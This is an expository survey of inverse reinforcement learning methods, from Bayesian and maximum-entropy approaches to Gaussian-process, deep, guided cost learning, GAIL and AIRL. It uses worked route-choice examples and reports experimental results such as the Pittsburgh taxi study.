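Ramachandran and Amir tested PolicyWalk on randomly generated MDPs with between 10 and 1,000 states and rewards drawn from a Gaussian distribution. They simulated two experts, one that learned by trial and error but stopped before reaching the optimal policy, and one that planned only a limited number of steps ahead. Neither expert's behavior matched the exponential formula exactly, yet PolicyWalk with a uniform prior recovered rewards closer to the true ones than Ng and Russell's method did, and its policies lost less reward. For one MDP with 16 states, they also compared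 samples from the posterior with the set of rewards that had produced the same trajectory, and the distributions looked very similar.

Choi and Kim tested MAP inference on a 24×24 grid with 36 features, using ten demonstrated trajectories of 50 steps each. The distance between the learned and true weights was 0.83 with the Gaussian prior that had generated the true weights, and 4.45 with a uniform prior. The resulting policies were about equally good, losing 0.16 and 0.13 in value respectively. The demonstrations were enough for apprenticeship learning, but most of the accuracy in the reward came from the prior, which a designer would rarely know in practice.

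Their second test was a car race with 3,150 states and five features. The true weight on high speed was 0.1, but the MAP estimate was 0.29 and the posterior mean was 0.32, so both learned policies drove fast for longer than the expert did. The expert reached the goal in 20 steps on average, the MAP policy in 25 and the policy for the posterior mean in 33.

### Ambiguity and error in the posterior

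We can add a fourth candidate, (0, 1), for a walker who minds mud but not distance. Route B's advantage is then 1, the same as under (1, 3), so the two candidates give every sequence of trips the same likelihood. With equal priors and α = 1, the posterior probability after the ten days is 0.26 for each of them and 0.49 for (1, 5). If (1, 3) is correct, years of records will rule out (1, 1) and (1, 5) but leave (1, 3) and (0, 1) at one half each.

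That remaining uncertainty matters after the landslide, when the muddy route is better under (1, 3) and the detour is better under (0, 1). Under the mean costs, 0.5 and 2, the two routes are equally good. A method that returned only one reward would have picked a route without indicating that the records were not enough to determine which was better. A learner with the posterior can ask the walker, or choose the route with the milder worst case.

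Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023) proved in *KD-BIRL* that, as data accumulate, the posterior of their Bayesian method concentrates on the set of rewards that predict the same behaviour as the true reward. They describe this as the first such guarantee for Bayesian IRL. All rewards in this set have the same likelihood, so only the prior distinguishes between them.

A posterior represents this ambiguity accurately only if the likelihood and the prior are right. If the designer had given (1, 3) three times the prior probability of each of the other two original candidates, its posterior probability would be 0.61, the mean cost of mud would fall to about 3.8, and after the landslide the robot would go through the mud instead of around it.

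An error in the model of the expert has similar effects. If the mud had frozen on the day the walker took route A, that trip says nothing about the three candidates, and the remaining nine days would put (1, 5) at 0.92 instead of 0.66. Nothing in the posterior warns the learner about the ice. More data makes such errors worse in one respect, because the posterior narrows around the wrong reward and the learner becomes more confident in it. (Theorems on a wrong likelihood make this precise.)

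### Larger environments

PolicyWalk has to check or update its plan for every proposed reward, and it may need thousands of proposals. In the abstract of *Improving the efficiency of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning*, Michini and How (2012) write that its inefficiencies rule it out "for even moderate problem sizes". They inferred rewards only in states similar to those the expert had visited, which made the sampler converge much faster without worse solutions. MAP inference is also faster than sampling because it looks only for a single peak of the posterior, but it gives up the full distribution, which was the reason for using Bayes' theorem.

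Another way to avoid planning is to use a different kind of evidence. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020) uses a likelihood based on rankings of whole demonstrations. Scoring a reward then requires only the feature totals of each demonstration, which the program computes once. This made it practical to run 200,000 sampling steps on Atari video games, but somebody must rank the demonstrations.

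KD-BIRL instead assumes that data from earlier tasks with known rewards are available. It estimates the likelihood of an action under a given reward from how often experts with similar rewards acted similarly, so it does not replan during sampling. Mandyam and colleagues tested it on grids from 2×2 to 10×10 and on a simulator of sepsis treatment. On the 5×5 grid, with 25 separate rewards to infer, the method found the goal but got the rewards of some other states wrong. Mandyam and colleagues therefore reduced the reward to two features on the 10×10 grid and compressed the simulator's 46 measurements and the treatment into three features.

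Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, were the first to use variational inference for Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. Variational inference fits a distribution from a simple family as closely as possible to the posterior, instead of sampling from it. In their method, AVRIL, one neural network outputs the mean and variance of the reward in each state, and a second outputs Q-values. A penalty keeps the rewards and Q-values consistent, and the networks train together without separate planning.

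AVRIL was tested on a small grid, on three standard control tasks (balancing a pole, swinging up a jointed arm and landing a spacecraft) and on hospital records of when doctors ventilated intensive-care patients or gave them antibiotics. It predicted the doctors' decisions at least as well as the methods it was compared with. Nobody knows the doctors' true reward, so the hospital data could not show whether AVRIL had recovered it. *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) later adapted the approach to language models.

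Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, went back to sampling but reversed its direction. Getting from rewards to optimal Q-values requires planning, while getting from Q-values to rewards takes one subtraction per state and action:

R(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ·E[max over a′ of Q*(s′, a′)]

If the best total reward the walker can expect is −4 at the fork and −3 one step later, the reward for that step is −1. The ValueWalk sampler proposes Q-values, derives the rewards from them in this way, and then applies the prior and the likelihood as before. On a grid with 9 states, ValueWalk took 0.20 seconds to produce the equivalent of one independent sample, and PolicyWalk took 0.86 seconds. With 144 states, ValueWalk took 0.77 seconds and PolicyWalk took 246. At that size, a thousand samples would take ValueWalk about 13 minutes and PolicyWalk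 nearly three days.

On AVRIL's three control tasks, ValueWalk needed fewer demonstrations than AVRIL to reach the expert's level, but it took 2 to 19 hours to train, compared with one to five minutes for AVRIL. On a 3×3 grid, AVRIL's distributions were far too narrow compared with ValueWalk's samples, and they made the true rewards of the goal and of a hazard look extremely unlikely. AVRIL keeps only one estimate of the Q-values and ties the rewards to it, which removes most of the real uncertainty.

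Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combine the two ideas in QVIRL, which fits a distribution over Q-values, including the correlations between them. They compared it with AVRIL and ValueWalk on 100 random 8×8 grids, with five demonstrations of at most five steps on each. QVIRL's 90% intervals contained the true reward in 90% of states, ValueWalk's in 89% and AVRIL's in 52%. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the optimal policy 100, the policies for the mean reward scored 71 for QVIRL, 75 for ValueWalk and −22 for AVRIL.

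QVIRL also learned to land a spacecraft, drive in a motorway simulator and play two Atari games, Pong and Space Invaders. It learned the Atari games from raw pixels, which no Bayesian IRL method had done before. From 20 demonstrations, it scored 19.7 on Pong and 701 on Space Invaders, close to the 20.0 and 740 of IQ-Learn, a leading imitation method that returns a single estimate. QVIRL's distribution over Q-values can also help choose which demonstration to request next.

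These results show that much of the computation spent on planning can be avoided, but Bajgar and colleagues tested the posterior itself only on small grids, where ValueWalk can provide a reference. In those tests, the learner had the exact prior that generated the rewards and the exact α that generated the behaviour. In another grid experiment, they gave QVIRL the wrong α. Slightly underestimating the expert's rationality generally did less harm than overestimating it, and even helped when there were few demonstrations. On the Atari games, they measured scores and how well QVIRL predicted the expert's actions, so the experiments show good apprenticeship learning from pixels but do not show whether the inferred rewards were right.

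## Maximum-entropy methods

Unlike Bayesian learners, which deal with ambiguity by keeping many rewards, maximum-entropy methods return a single reward. They start from Abbeel and Ng's condition that the learner's feature expectations should equal the expert's. Many policies can satisfy it, so the methods add a rule for choosing among them.

*Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a driver who covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month. A model of this driver should produce the same totals over the same trips. One model could spread them over many plausible routes. Another could avoid interstates and bridges on every trip but one, and on that trip circle the interstate and cross bridges until it reached both totals. Both models match the driver's feature totals, but the second is useless for predicting where the driver will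 go.

Under the principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist E. T. Jaynes set out in 1957, one chooses the most random distribution that fits the evidence. Entropy measures the randomness:

H = −Σ P(τ)·log P(τ)

Here P(τ) is the probability of a trajectory τ, the sum runs over all trajectories, and log is the natural logarithm. Entropy is zero when one trajectory is certain and highest when all are equally likely. A lower-entropy distribution would favour some trajectories for reasons not based on the features.

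With only the original two routes, the maximum-entropy principle is not needed, because the walker can average 3.8 steps and 0.1 muddy steps only by taking route B 90% of the time. But suppose route B divides after its first step into two dry lanes of equal length. Any split of the 90% between the lanes now gives the same averages. The entropy is 0.33 if the full 90% goes to one lane and 0.95 if it is split evenly, so the maximum-entropy model assigns each lane a probability of 45%.

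### From entropy to an exponential rule

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, were the first to apply the principle to IRL. Let φ(τ) be the discounted total of each feature along a trajectory. The problem is then to

maximise −Σ P(τ)·log P(τ)

subject to Σ P(τ)·φ(τ) = μ(expert) and Σ P(τ) = 1

The standard way to solve such a problem is to give each constraint a multiplier, which acts as a price for violating it. Let w be the list of multipliers for the features and c the multiplier for the total probability. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each P(τ) is zero:

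−log P(τ) − 1 + w·φ(τ) + c = 0

Solving for P(τ) gives

P(τ) = exp(w·φ(τ)) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(w·φ(τ)) over all trajectories and makes the probabilities add up to one. The multipliers now do the work of reward weights, since w·φ(τ) is the total reward of the trajectory. Trajectories with equal rewards have equal probabilities, and one extra unit of reward multiplies the probability by e, or about 2.7.

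Under this rule, the zero reward also no longer explains all behavior. With all weights at zero, the model gives each of the two routes a probability of one half, which fits the ten days badly.

The derivation assumes a deterministic environment, in which each action has exactly one result, because only then can an agent choose any probability distribution over trajectories.

### Chance outcomes and the risky path

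For environments with chance outcomes, Ziebart and colleagues used an approximation in 2008. They assumed that the randomness has little effect on behaviour, and multiplied the weight of each trajectory by the probability of its transitions:

P(τ) ≈ exp(w·φ(τ)) / Z × (product of the transition probabilities along τ)

Gleave and Toyer show what can go wrong with a four-state environment called RiskyPath, simplified from an example in Ziebart's thesis. The agent can reach a goal by a sure path of two moves. It can also try a shortcut, which leads straight to the goal half the time and into a trap the other half. The goal is worth 1 and the trap −100, so the shortcut has an expected reward of −49.5. If rewards arrive on entering a state and γ is 0.1, the approximation gives these figures:

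| Trajectory | Discounted reward | Chance of the outcome | Weight | Model's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure path to the goal | 0.1 | 1 | 1.105 | 45% |
| Shortcut, reaches the goal | 1 | 0.5 | 1.359 | 55% |
| Shortcut, falls into the trap | −100 | 0.5 | almost 0 | almost 0% |

The modelled agent prefers the shortcut and almost never falls into the trap. No real policy can do this, because half of all attempts at the shortcut end in the trap. The formula lets the agent select the lucky outcome for a penalty of log 2. Gleave and Toyer's version of the problem needs a small discount factor, but a larger goal reward has the same effect. With a goal reward of 10 and γ = 0.9, the shortcut's share is 58%.

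Making the trap worse does not make the modelled agent more careful, because the weight of the unlucky trajectory is already close to zero. A learner that uses this formula therefore cannot explain an expert's caution by inferring a worse trap. It would have to lower its estimate of the goal's value instead.

### Causal entropy

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, traced the fault to the order in which information arrives. An agent learns the outcome of an action only after taking it, so future states cannot influence earlier choices. They replaced the entropy of whole trajectories with causal entropy, which counts only the randomness in the agent's choices, given what the agent knows at the time. Gleave and Toyer write it, with discounting, as

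H(π) = E[ −Σ γ^t·log π(a_t | s_t) ]

where t numbers the steps. The entropy of a whole trajectory is this quantity plus the entropy of the environment's transitions. Maximising the sum therefore favours actions with uncertain results, simply because they are uncertain. Maximising causal entropy removes that bias. In a deterministic environment the transitions have no entropy, so both versions give the same answer.

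On RiskyPath, the causal version compares the sure path's 0.1 with the shortcut's average of −49.5, so the probability of taking the shortcut falls from 55% to about 3 × 10⁻²².

Ziebart and colleagues also proved in 2010 that the maximum-causal-entropy policy minimizes the worst-case log-loss in predicting actions, over all behaviours with the observed feature expectations. Log-loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to what actually happened. The guarantee requires correct transition probabilities and concerns predictions, so it does not imply that the weights are the expert's own.

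### Soft value iteration

Gleave and Toyer derive the method for tasks with a fixed number of steps. They look for the policy with the highest causal entropy among those with μ(π) = μ(expert). As before, they turn the constraint into a priced term, which gives a function called the Lagrangian:

Λ(π, w) = H(π) + w·(μ(π) − μ(expert))

The solution comes from maximising Λ over policies for given weights, and then choosing the weights that make this maximum as small as possible. For given weights, w·μ(expert) is a constant and drops out of the first task. What remains is H(π) + w·μ(π), the expected reward plus a bonus for acting randomly. Setting the derivative with respect to each action probability to zero yields three equations:

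Q_t(s, a) = w·φ(s, a) + γ·E[V_t+1(s′)]

V_t(s) = log Σ_a exp(Q_t(s, a))

π_t(a | s) = exp(Q_t(s, a) − V_t(s))

V_t+1 is the value at the next step, and s′ is the next state. At the last step, Q equals the reward because no steps follow. Soft value iteration starts there and works backwards to the first step. In ordinary value iteration, a standard planning method, V is the largest Q-value. Soft value iteration replaces that maximum with the logarithm of a sum, and every action keeps some probability.

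For the walker with penalties w1 = 1 and w2 = 3, route A has a reward of −5 and route B has a reward of −4. The soft value of the fork is log(e⁻⁵ + e⁻⁴) = −3.69, and the probability of route B is exp(−4 + 3.69), or 73%. The soft value is higher than the reward of route B because it adds the entropy bonus for a 73–27 split, 0.58, to the walker's average reward of −4.27.

The weights remain to be found. The slope of the maximised Lagrangian with respect to them is

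μ(π) − μ(expert)

the difference between the model's feature expectations and the expert's. The whole algorithm repeats the loop of guessing, planning, comparing and adjusting:

1. Start with any weights, such as zero.
2. Run soft value iteration backwards from the last step to get the policy π.
3. Run π forwards from the starting state, working out how often the agent visits each state and takes each action, and add up the features to get μ(π).
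4. Change the weights by a small multiple of μ(expert) − μ(π).
5. Return to step 2 until the two sets of feature expectations agree.

Step 2 is planning, and the loop repeats it every time the weights change. Gleave and Toyer observe that evaluating the maximised Lagrangian "reduces to solving a planning problem". In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe a full solution of the soft equations at each iteration, and add that the classic method works only when a program can list all the states. The method does avoid listing all the trajectories, whose number grows exponentially with the number of steps. Some introductions to the field say it also avoids forward reinforcement learning, but this is true only in the sense that it needs no trial and error, because the learner knows the transition probabilities.

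### The same answer from maximum likelihood

Statisticians often fit a model by choosing the parameters that make the data most probable. Gleave and Toyer show that this leads to the same algorithm. If the expert follows the soft policy for weights w, the average log-likelihood of a demonstration is

L(w) = w·μ(expert) − V_0(s_0) + constant

because the soft values of successive steps cancel, leaving only the value of the starting state. The slope of V_0 is μ(π), so the slope of L is μ(expert) − μ(π), the direction in step 4. (When γ is below 1, this likelihood gives less weight to later actions.) The cancellation assumes that next states turn up in the demonstrations as often as the transition probabilities imply, which is only roughly true of a small sample.

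Fitting by likelihood does not require a linear reward. In step 4, the gradient of any reward function with respect to its parameters can replace the features. The feature-matching argument no longer applies, but Gleave and Toyer report that the method still seems to work well in practice. Neural versions rely on this substitution.

Small samples cause another difficulty. If the walker had taken route B on all ten days, the model could match that record only by giving route A a probability of zero. No finite weights can do this, so the weights would grow without limit. Ziebart and colleagues suggest allowing a small mismatch in the features, which in the 2008 version is equivalent to penalising large weights. They also calculate that the number of demonstrations needed for a given accuracy grows only with the logarithm of the number of features.

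### How this differs from Boltzmann rationality

Ramachandran and Amir's model of the expert, known as Boltzmann rationality, is also exponential in a Q-value. It gives the same probabilities as the maximum-entropy model when the expert makes only one decision, but the two differ when more decisions follow. Boltzmann rationality uses Q*, the value of an action if the expert acts optimally from the next step on. The maximum-entropy model instead uses the soft Q-value, which is calculated as if the expert continues to randomise and includes a bonus for doing so. Rawat and Rust describe random choice as an optimisation error in the Bayesian model and as optimal in the maximum-entropy model, where the agent values entropy.

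The effect appears when route B splits into two dry lanes. The second lane adds ln 2, or 0.69, to the soft value of route B. If the two lanes together have a 90% share, the maximum-entropy model gives w2 − 2·w1 = ln 4.5, or 1.50. Boltzmann rationality with α = 1 doesn't account for the number of lanes and gives ln 9, or 2.20. The two models therefore infer different penalties for mud from the same ten days on the same map.

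Ziebart and colleagues regard this as a fault in the Boltzmann model. In their example, three equally good paths lead from A to B, and two of them share their first stretch. The maximum-entropy model gives each path a probability of one third. The Boltzmann model gives half to the path that branches off alone and a quarter to each of the others, and it gives different probabilities for the return trip. They call this label bias, a term from the study of sequence models, and note that it can make the best behaviour less probable than a worse one. They also note that fitting the Boltzmann model can get stuck at a local optimum that isn't the global one, whereas in a deterministic environment every local optimum of the maximum-entropy likelihood is global.

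The argument is convincing if the three paths are real alternatives. But counting paths makes the result depend on how finely the map divides the streets. If the two dry lanes are two sides of one street, listing them separately doubles the weight of the dry route, even though few walkers would see them as separate options.

### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues developed the method to model how drivers choose routes. They recorded the positions of 25 Yellow Cab drivers around Pittsburgh for 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving. They cut the recordings into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30% of these as too short, too circular or too noisy. They trained on a fifth of the remaining trips and tested on the other 7,403. As far as they knew, no earlier IRL work had used more demonstration data.

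The researchers modeled the road network as a deterministic MDP with over 300,000 states, one for each road segment, and 900,000 actions, one for each transition between segments. The 22 features were the miles driven on each category of road, classed by type, speed and number of lanes, and the number of turns of each kind. Each destination defines a slightly different MDP, but the same weights applied to all of them. To save time, the researchers limited the model to a class of reasonably good paths for each trip.

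Given the start and end of a test trip, each method predicted a path:

| Method | Average share of distance matched | Trips with at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Boltzmann model, most probable path | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Boltzmann model, cheapest path | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The improvements were statistically significant. The maximum-entropy model was only slightly better than the Boltzmann model at predicting a single path, but on average it gave the drivers' actual paths nearly three times as much probability. Rawat and Rust summarise the study as correctly predicting nearly 80% of paths, but that figure is the share of distance predicted correctly. The predicted path largely agreed with the driver's on only 53% of trips.

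The learned costs can be read as times. If interstate driving is fixed at 65 miles per hour, each additional road segment adds 1.4 seconds, which discourages routes made up of many short roads. The model can also predict a driver's destination. It compares the path so far with good routes to each possible destination, so it gives destinations in the east of the city a low probability when a cab is heading west.

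The environment was large, but its map was known and deterministic, and the reward was a simple weighted sum of 22 features that the researchers had chosen. The model also used a single reward for all 25 drivers. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* reports a survey in which 21 students chose among seven routes between two familiar places. No more than eight students chose the same route in any of six situations, such as rush hour or after snow. Some of the randomness in the fitted model may therefore reflect differences between drivers or circumstances. Nobody knew the drivers' true reward, so the study tested the model's predictions but could not test whether it recovered that reward.

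In 2010, Ziebart and colleagues tested the causal-entropy method on a simulated helicopter with a known cost function. They generated five poor demonstrations of hovering by adding noise to the actions of an optimal controller. No cost function made flights like these optimal, and the controller that maximum margin planning produced did badly. The causal-entropy method matched the demonstrations' features despite the noise, and the optimal controller for the costs it learned did better than the demonstrations under the original costs. When the cost function is quadratic, as it was here, theory guarantees that this controller will do at least as well as the demonstrations. However, the researchers had given the learner the right form of cost function.

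In an earlier extended abstract, also titled *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey claim the same guarantee of near-expert performance as Abbeel and Ng.

### The same model in economics

Economists had reached an equivalent model, called dynamic discrete choice, two decades earlier. They use it to infer people's preferences from sequences of decisions and to predict how behaviour would change under new taxes or prices. John Rust, who co-wrote the 2026 survey, published the central formula in 1987, extending Daniel McFadden's 1973 work on single choices.

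In the economists' version, the agent never randomises or makes mistakes. Each available action has a reward r(s, a) that the observer can model, plus a shock that only the agent sees, and the agent takes the action with the highest total. Suppose the shocks are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped with a longer tail on the right. The observer then sees action a with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), where Q satisfies the equations of soft value iteration. The average shock on the chosen action equals the entropy bonus.

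Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that the same reward yields the same Q-values, policy and distribution of trajectories in both models, provided the shocks have mean zero and a standard spread and the entropy bonus is of matching size. Records of states and actions therefore cannot distinguish the two models.

The two accounts nevertheless explain the walker's muddy day differently. In the economist's account, something missing from the records, such as the mud being frozen, made route A the right choice that day. In the entropy account, the walker gains from varying the route. Rawat and Rust find it unclear why people should care about the entropy of their own behaviour, which makes hidden reasons the more natural explanation. But that explanation depends on restrictive assumptions, which economists adopted largely to keep the computation manageable. One is that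 the unrecorded factors, or shocks, are independent from one step to the next, which is false if the mud stays frozen for a week.

Economists also arrived at the same algorithm. Rust's nested fixed-point method has an outer loop that adjusts the reward's parameters to raise the likelihood, and an inner loop that solves the soft equations for each new set of parameters.

### The entropy calculation on the two routes

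With the original two routes, the maximum-entropy model gives the same probabilities as Boltzmann rationality with α = 1, so route B has a 90% share exactly when w2 − 2·w1 = ln 9 = 2.197. Every pair of penalties (w1, w2) on this line fits the ten days perfectly, including (0, 2.197), (1, 4.197) and (10, 22.197). The principle of maximum entropy selects one distribution over the routes but doesn't determine which of these rewards is correct, so the reward the algorithm returns depends on its starting penalties and how it updates them.

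Starting from zero, the model uses each route half the time and averages 3 steps and 0.5 muddy steps. The walker averages 3.8 and 0.1. The model has too few steps and too much mud, so the first update lowers the penalty for a step and raises the penalty for mud, in the proportion −0.8 to 0.4. Every later update has the same proportion, because moving a day from route A to route B always adds two steps and removes one muddy step. The learner travels in a straight line and stops at

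(w1, w2) = (−0.879, 0.439)

As under Abbeel and Ng's maximum-margin rule, which gave weights in the same proportion, each step counts as a benefit.

If they start from (1, 3), the same updates stop at a different point, (0.521, 3.239). For the taxi drivers, Ziebart and colleagues used a different update, which multiplies each cost by a positive factor, so positive costs stay positive. Starting from (1, 1), this update ends at (0.158, 2.514). All three results predict route B on exactly 90% of days, but their predictions can differ once the routes change.

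A map with more routes would rule out some of these answers. Suppose there were a dry loop near the fork that the walker could circle any number of times but never did. If each step earned a positive reward, every extra circuit would make a walk more probable, and endless circling would leave almost no probability for the direct ways home. The learner would have to give steps a negative reward to fit a walker who never circles.

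## Rewards represented by neural networks

Most of the methods so far build the reward as a weighted sum of features chosen by a designer. A weighted sum cannot make the importance of one feature depend on another. Suppose the walker dislikes mud in good shoes but does not mind it in boots. With one feature for a muddy step and one for good shoes, the mud weight must be zero to fit the trips in boots, and then mud makes no difference in good shoes either. A designer can add a third feature for a muddy step in good shoes, but has to think of it first, and a hundred features have 4,950 possible pairs to consider.

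### Gaussian processes

In 2011, Levine, Popović and Koltun, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, presented a learner that finds such combinations itself. It treats the reward as an unknown function of the features and assumes that similar states have similar rewards. A Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, expresses this assumption through a measure of similarity between states i and j:

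k(i, j) = β·exp(−½·Σ λₙ·(xᵢₙ − xⱼₙ)²)

Here xᵢₙ is the value of feature n in state i, β sets how much rewards vary overall, and λₙ sets how much feature n matters. A feature with λₙ = 0 has no effect. The learner searches for rewards and values of λ that make the demonstrations probable under the maximum-entropy model while keeping the reward function simple. It fits rewards only for a sample of states and interpolates the rest, because the computation grows with the cube of the sample size.

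The first test used a 32×32 grid with coloured objects. States near an object of the first colour had a positive reward if they were also near an object of the second colour, and a negative reward otherwise. No weighted sum of "near the first colour" and "near the second colour" can produce this pattern. With at least 16 eight-step demonstrations, the Gaussian-process method learned rewards that produced policies as good as those for the true reward. Linear maximum-entropy IRL did worse.

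In the second test, a driver on a simulated motorway went as fast as possible but slowed down near police vehicles. On the original road, with features divided into discrete ranges, the new method was only slightly better than the linear one, but on new roads it was much better. The linear reward had roughly fitted the behaviour without capturing the link between speed and police, and this error became obvious only on the new roads.

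Levine and colleagues chose these tasks to be hard for linear methods, and expected little difference between their method and linear ones where good linear features are available. Their method still needs a designer to supply basic features, such as the distance to the nearest police vehicle.

### Deep maximum-entropy IRL

A neural network can take raw input, such as the pixels of an image, and form its own features in its inner layers. Training it requires a signal that shows whether the reward in each state should go up or down. The maximum-entropy likelihood L provides one. For a network with parameters θ, its slope is

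∂L/∂θ = Σ [ρ_expert(s, a) − ρ_model(s, a)] · ∂R_θ(s, a)/∂θ

where ρ(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times that the expert or the model takes action a in state s, and the sum runs over all states and actions. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for training neural networks, supplies the last factor. When the reward is linear, that factor is simply the feature list φ(s, a), and the formula reduces to the gap in feature expectations from the previous section.

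Training follows the same loop as in linear maximum-entropy IRL, but it backpropagates the difference between the model's and the expert's state visits through the network to update its parameters, instead of updating a list of weights directly.

If all rewards start at zero, the modelled walker takes each route half the time. This gives 0.5 muddy steps and 2.5 dry steps a day, compared with the real walker's 0.1 and 3.7. The signal is the difference, −0.4 for muddy steps and +1.2 for dry ones. But the signal for the dry step on route A by itself is also −0.4. A network that treated places as unrelated would lower the reward for that dry step as much as for the muddy one. A network can learn about mud only if muddy places have similar inputs.

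Wulfmeier and colleagues published maximum-entropy deep IRL in 2015. According to Gleave and Toyer, it was one of the first extensions of this kind and learned rewards in grid environments from pixels. It did not need hand-made features but, like the linear method, still required exact planning with known transition probabilities and a list of all the states.

### Guided cost learning

Guided cost learning, a 2016 method by Finn, Levine and Abbeel, replaces exact planning with sampling. *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games* (Tucker, Gleave and Russell, 2018) describes it as the first algorithm to learn nonlinear rewards over infinitely many states with unknown transition probabilities.

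The learner needs the average behaviour of the maximum-entropy model, which gives each trajectory τ a probability proportional to exp(R(τ)), where R(τ) is its total reward. Drawing trajectories from this model directly would require solving the planning problem. The learner instead draws them from a policy q that it already has, and corrects for the difference by giving each one the weight

exp(R(τ)) / q(τ)

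For example, with penalties of 1 per step and 3 more for mud, routes A and B have rewards of −5 and −4. Suppose q produces eight trips by route A and two by route B. Each trip by route A has a weight of e⁻⁵/0.8 = 0.0084, and each by route B has a weight of e⁻⁴/0.2 = 0.092. Route B then makes up 73% of the total weight, the same share as in exact planning.

This correction, known as importance sampling, fails if q almost never produces the trajectories that matter. The learner therefore improves q with a few steps of reinforcement learning after each change to the reward, which saves most of the computation needed to train q to the optimum each time. Gleave and Toyer add that the original method needed several extra techniques to work in practice, including a network design suited to tasks with a goal to reach. The theory behind it also assumes that each action has only one possible result.

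### Imitation with a discriminator

Another way to avoid exact planning comes from generative adversarial networks, which train two neural networks against each other. A generator produces samples, such as images, and a discriminator estimates the probability that a given sample is real. Training continues until the discriminator can do no better than guess.

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, uses a policy as the generator. The discriminator receives a state and an action and estimates the probability that they came from the expert. The policy learns to maximize this estimate. Once the policy matches the expert, the discriminator outputs 0.5 for every state and action, so its output no longer indicates what the expert wanted.

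In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) therefore do not count GAIL as IRL. In *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) also place GAIL and its descendants outside IRL, but other recent papers list GAIL among IRL methods. A good score for "adversarial IRL" may thus come from a method that has no reusable reward.

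### Adversarial IRL

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), the method of Fu and colleagues, obtains a reward by restricting the form of the discriminator:

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / [exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s)]

The policy π is known, so f is the only part of D that needs training. The policy then trains on the reward log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f(s, a) − log π(a | s). The second term is the entropy bonus from the maximum-entropy model, so f serves as that model's reward.

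When the policy matches the expert, D is again 0.5 everywhere, but now this requires exp(f) to equal the expert's policy. For the walker, f at the fork is ln 0.9 = −0.11 for route B and ln 0.1 = −2.30 for route A. At every later step, f is zero because only one action is available. This f reproduces the walker's behaviour exactly, but it encodes only the probability of each choice, not the reasons for it. If a landslide lengthened route B to a hundred steps, a robot using f as its reward would still prefer route B.

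Fu and colleagues separate the reasons from the decision by splitting f into two networks:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γ·h(s′) − h(s)

Here s′ is the next state. The terms with h form a shaping term, an addition to the reward that never changes which policy is optimal. Ideally, g is the expert's reward in each state and h is the state's value, which depends on the environment. After training, the learner discards h and uses g in other environments.

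Training repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy to collect trajectories.
2. Train g and h so that the discriminator separates these trajectories from the expert's.
3. Recompute the reward log D − log(1 − D).
4. Improve the policy on this reward with any reinforcement-learning method.

### When g is the true reward

Gleave and Toyer prove that g equals the true reward, up to a constant, under these conditions:

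- The expert follows the maximum-entropy model.
- The true reward depends only on the current state.
- Each action has exactly one result.
- All states are linked, as explained below.
- Training reaches the global optimum.

Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them, or if a chain of such pairs connects them. On a grid coloured like a chessboard, where every move goes to a neighbouring square, each move changes the colour of the square, so white squares are never linked to black ones. Adding an action for staying put links all the squares.

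The two-route map fails this condition. The fork links the first places on the two routes, but each later place has only one successor. The learner can so assign the whole difference in reward between the routes to any one place along them, and h will compensate for the change. If the walker could also stand still anywhere, all the places would be linked, and how often the walker paused at each place would provide evidence about that place's reward.

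Fu and colleagues write that all the environments in their experiments satisfy the condition. Gleave and Toyer could not determine whether standard simulated-robot tasks and Atari games satisfy it. They also point out that AIRL is not guaranteed to reach the global optimum and that many environments have random outcomes. In such an environment, two actions of different value can lead to the same next state, in which case no function of the current and next states alone can represent f.

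### The transfer tests

The first test of AIRL used small random MDPs in which one of the 16 states had a reward of 1. When the learned reward could depend only on the state, AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant. When it could also depend on the action, AIRL recovered a reward with shaping mixed in. After the transition probabilities changed, this second reward led to a policy only slightly better than random.

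In the second test, an agent learned to reach a goal in a small maze, and then the researchers moved the opening in the wall to the other side. Only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. Rewards that also depended on the action led the agent back along the old path, which the wall now blocked.

The third test used a simulated four-legged robot that ran forwards. After AIRL had learned the reward, the researchers shrank and disabled the two front legs and trained a new policy. These were the scores under the true reward:

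| Method | Score with two disabled legs |
|---|---|
| Policy trained on the true reward | 315.5 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | 130.3 |
| Guided cost learning in adversarial form, state-only reward | −43.4 |
| GAIL, original policy reused | −58.8 |

With the AIRL reward, the robot turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, a gait that appeared in none of the demonstrations. The other methods did not move it forwards at all. AIRL captured part of the goal, but its policy scored only 41% of what was achievable with the true reward, which measured little more than forward progress.

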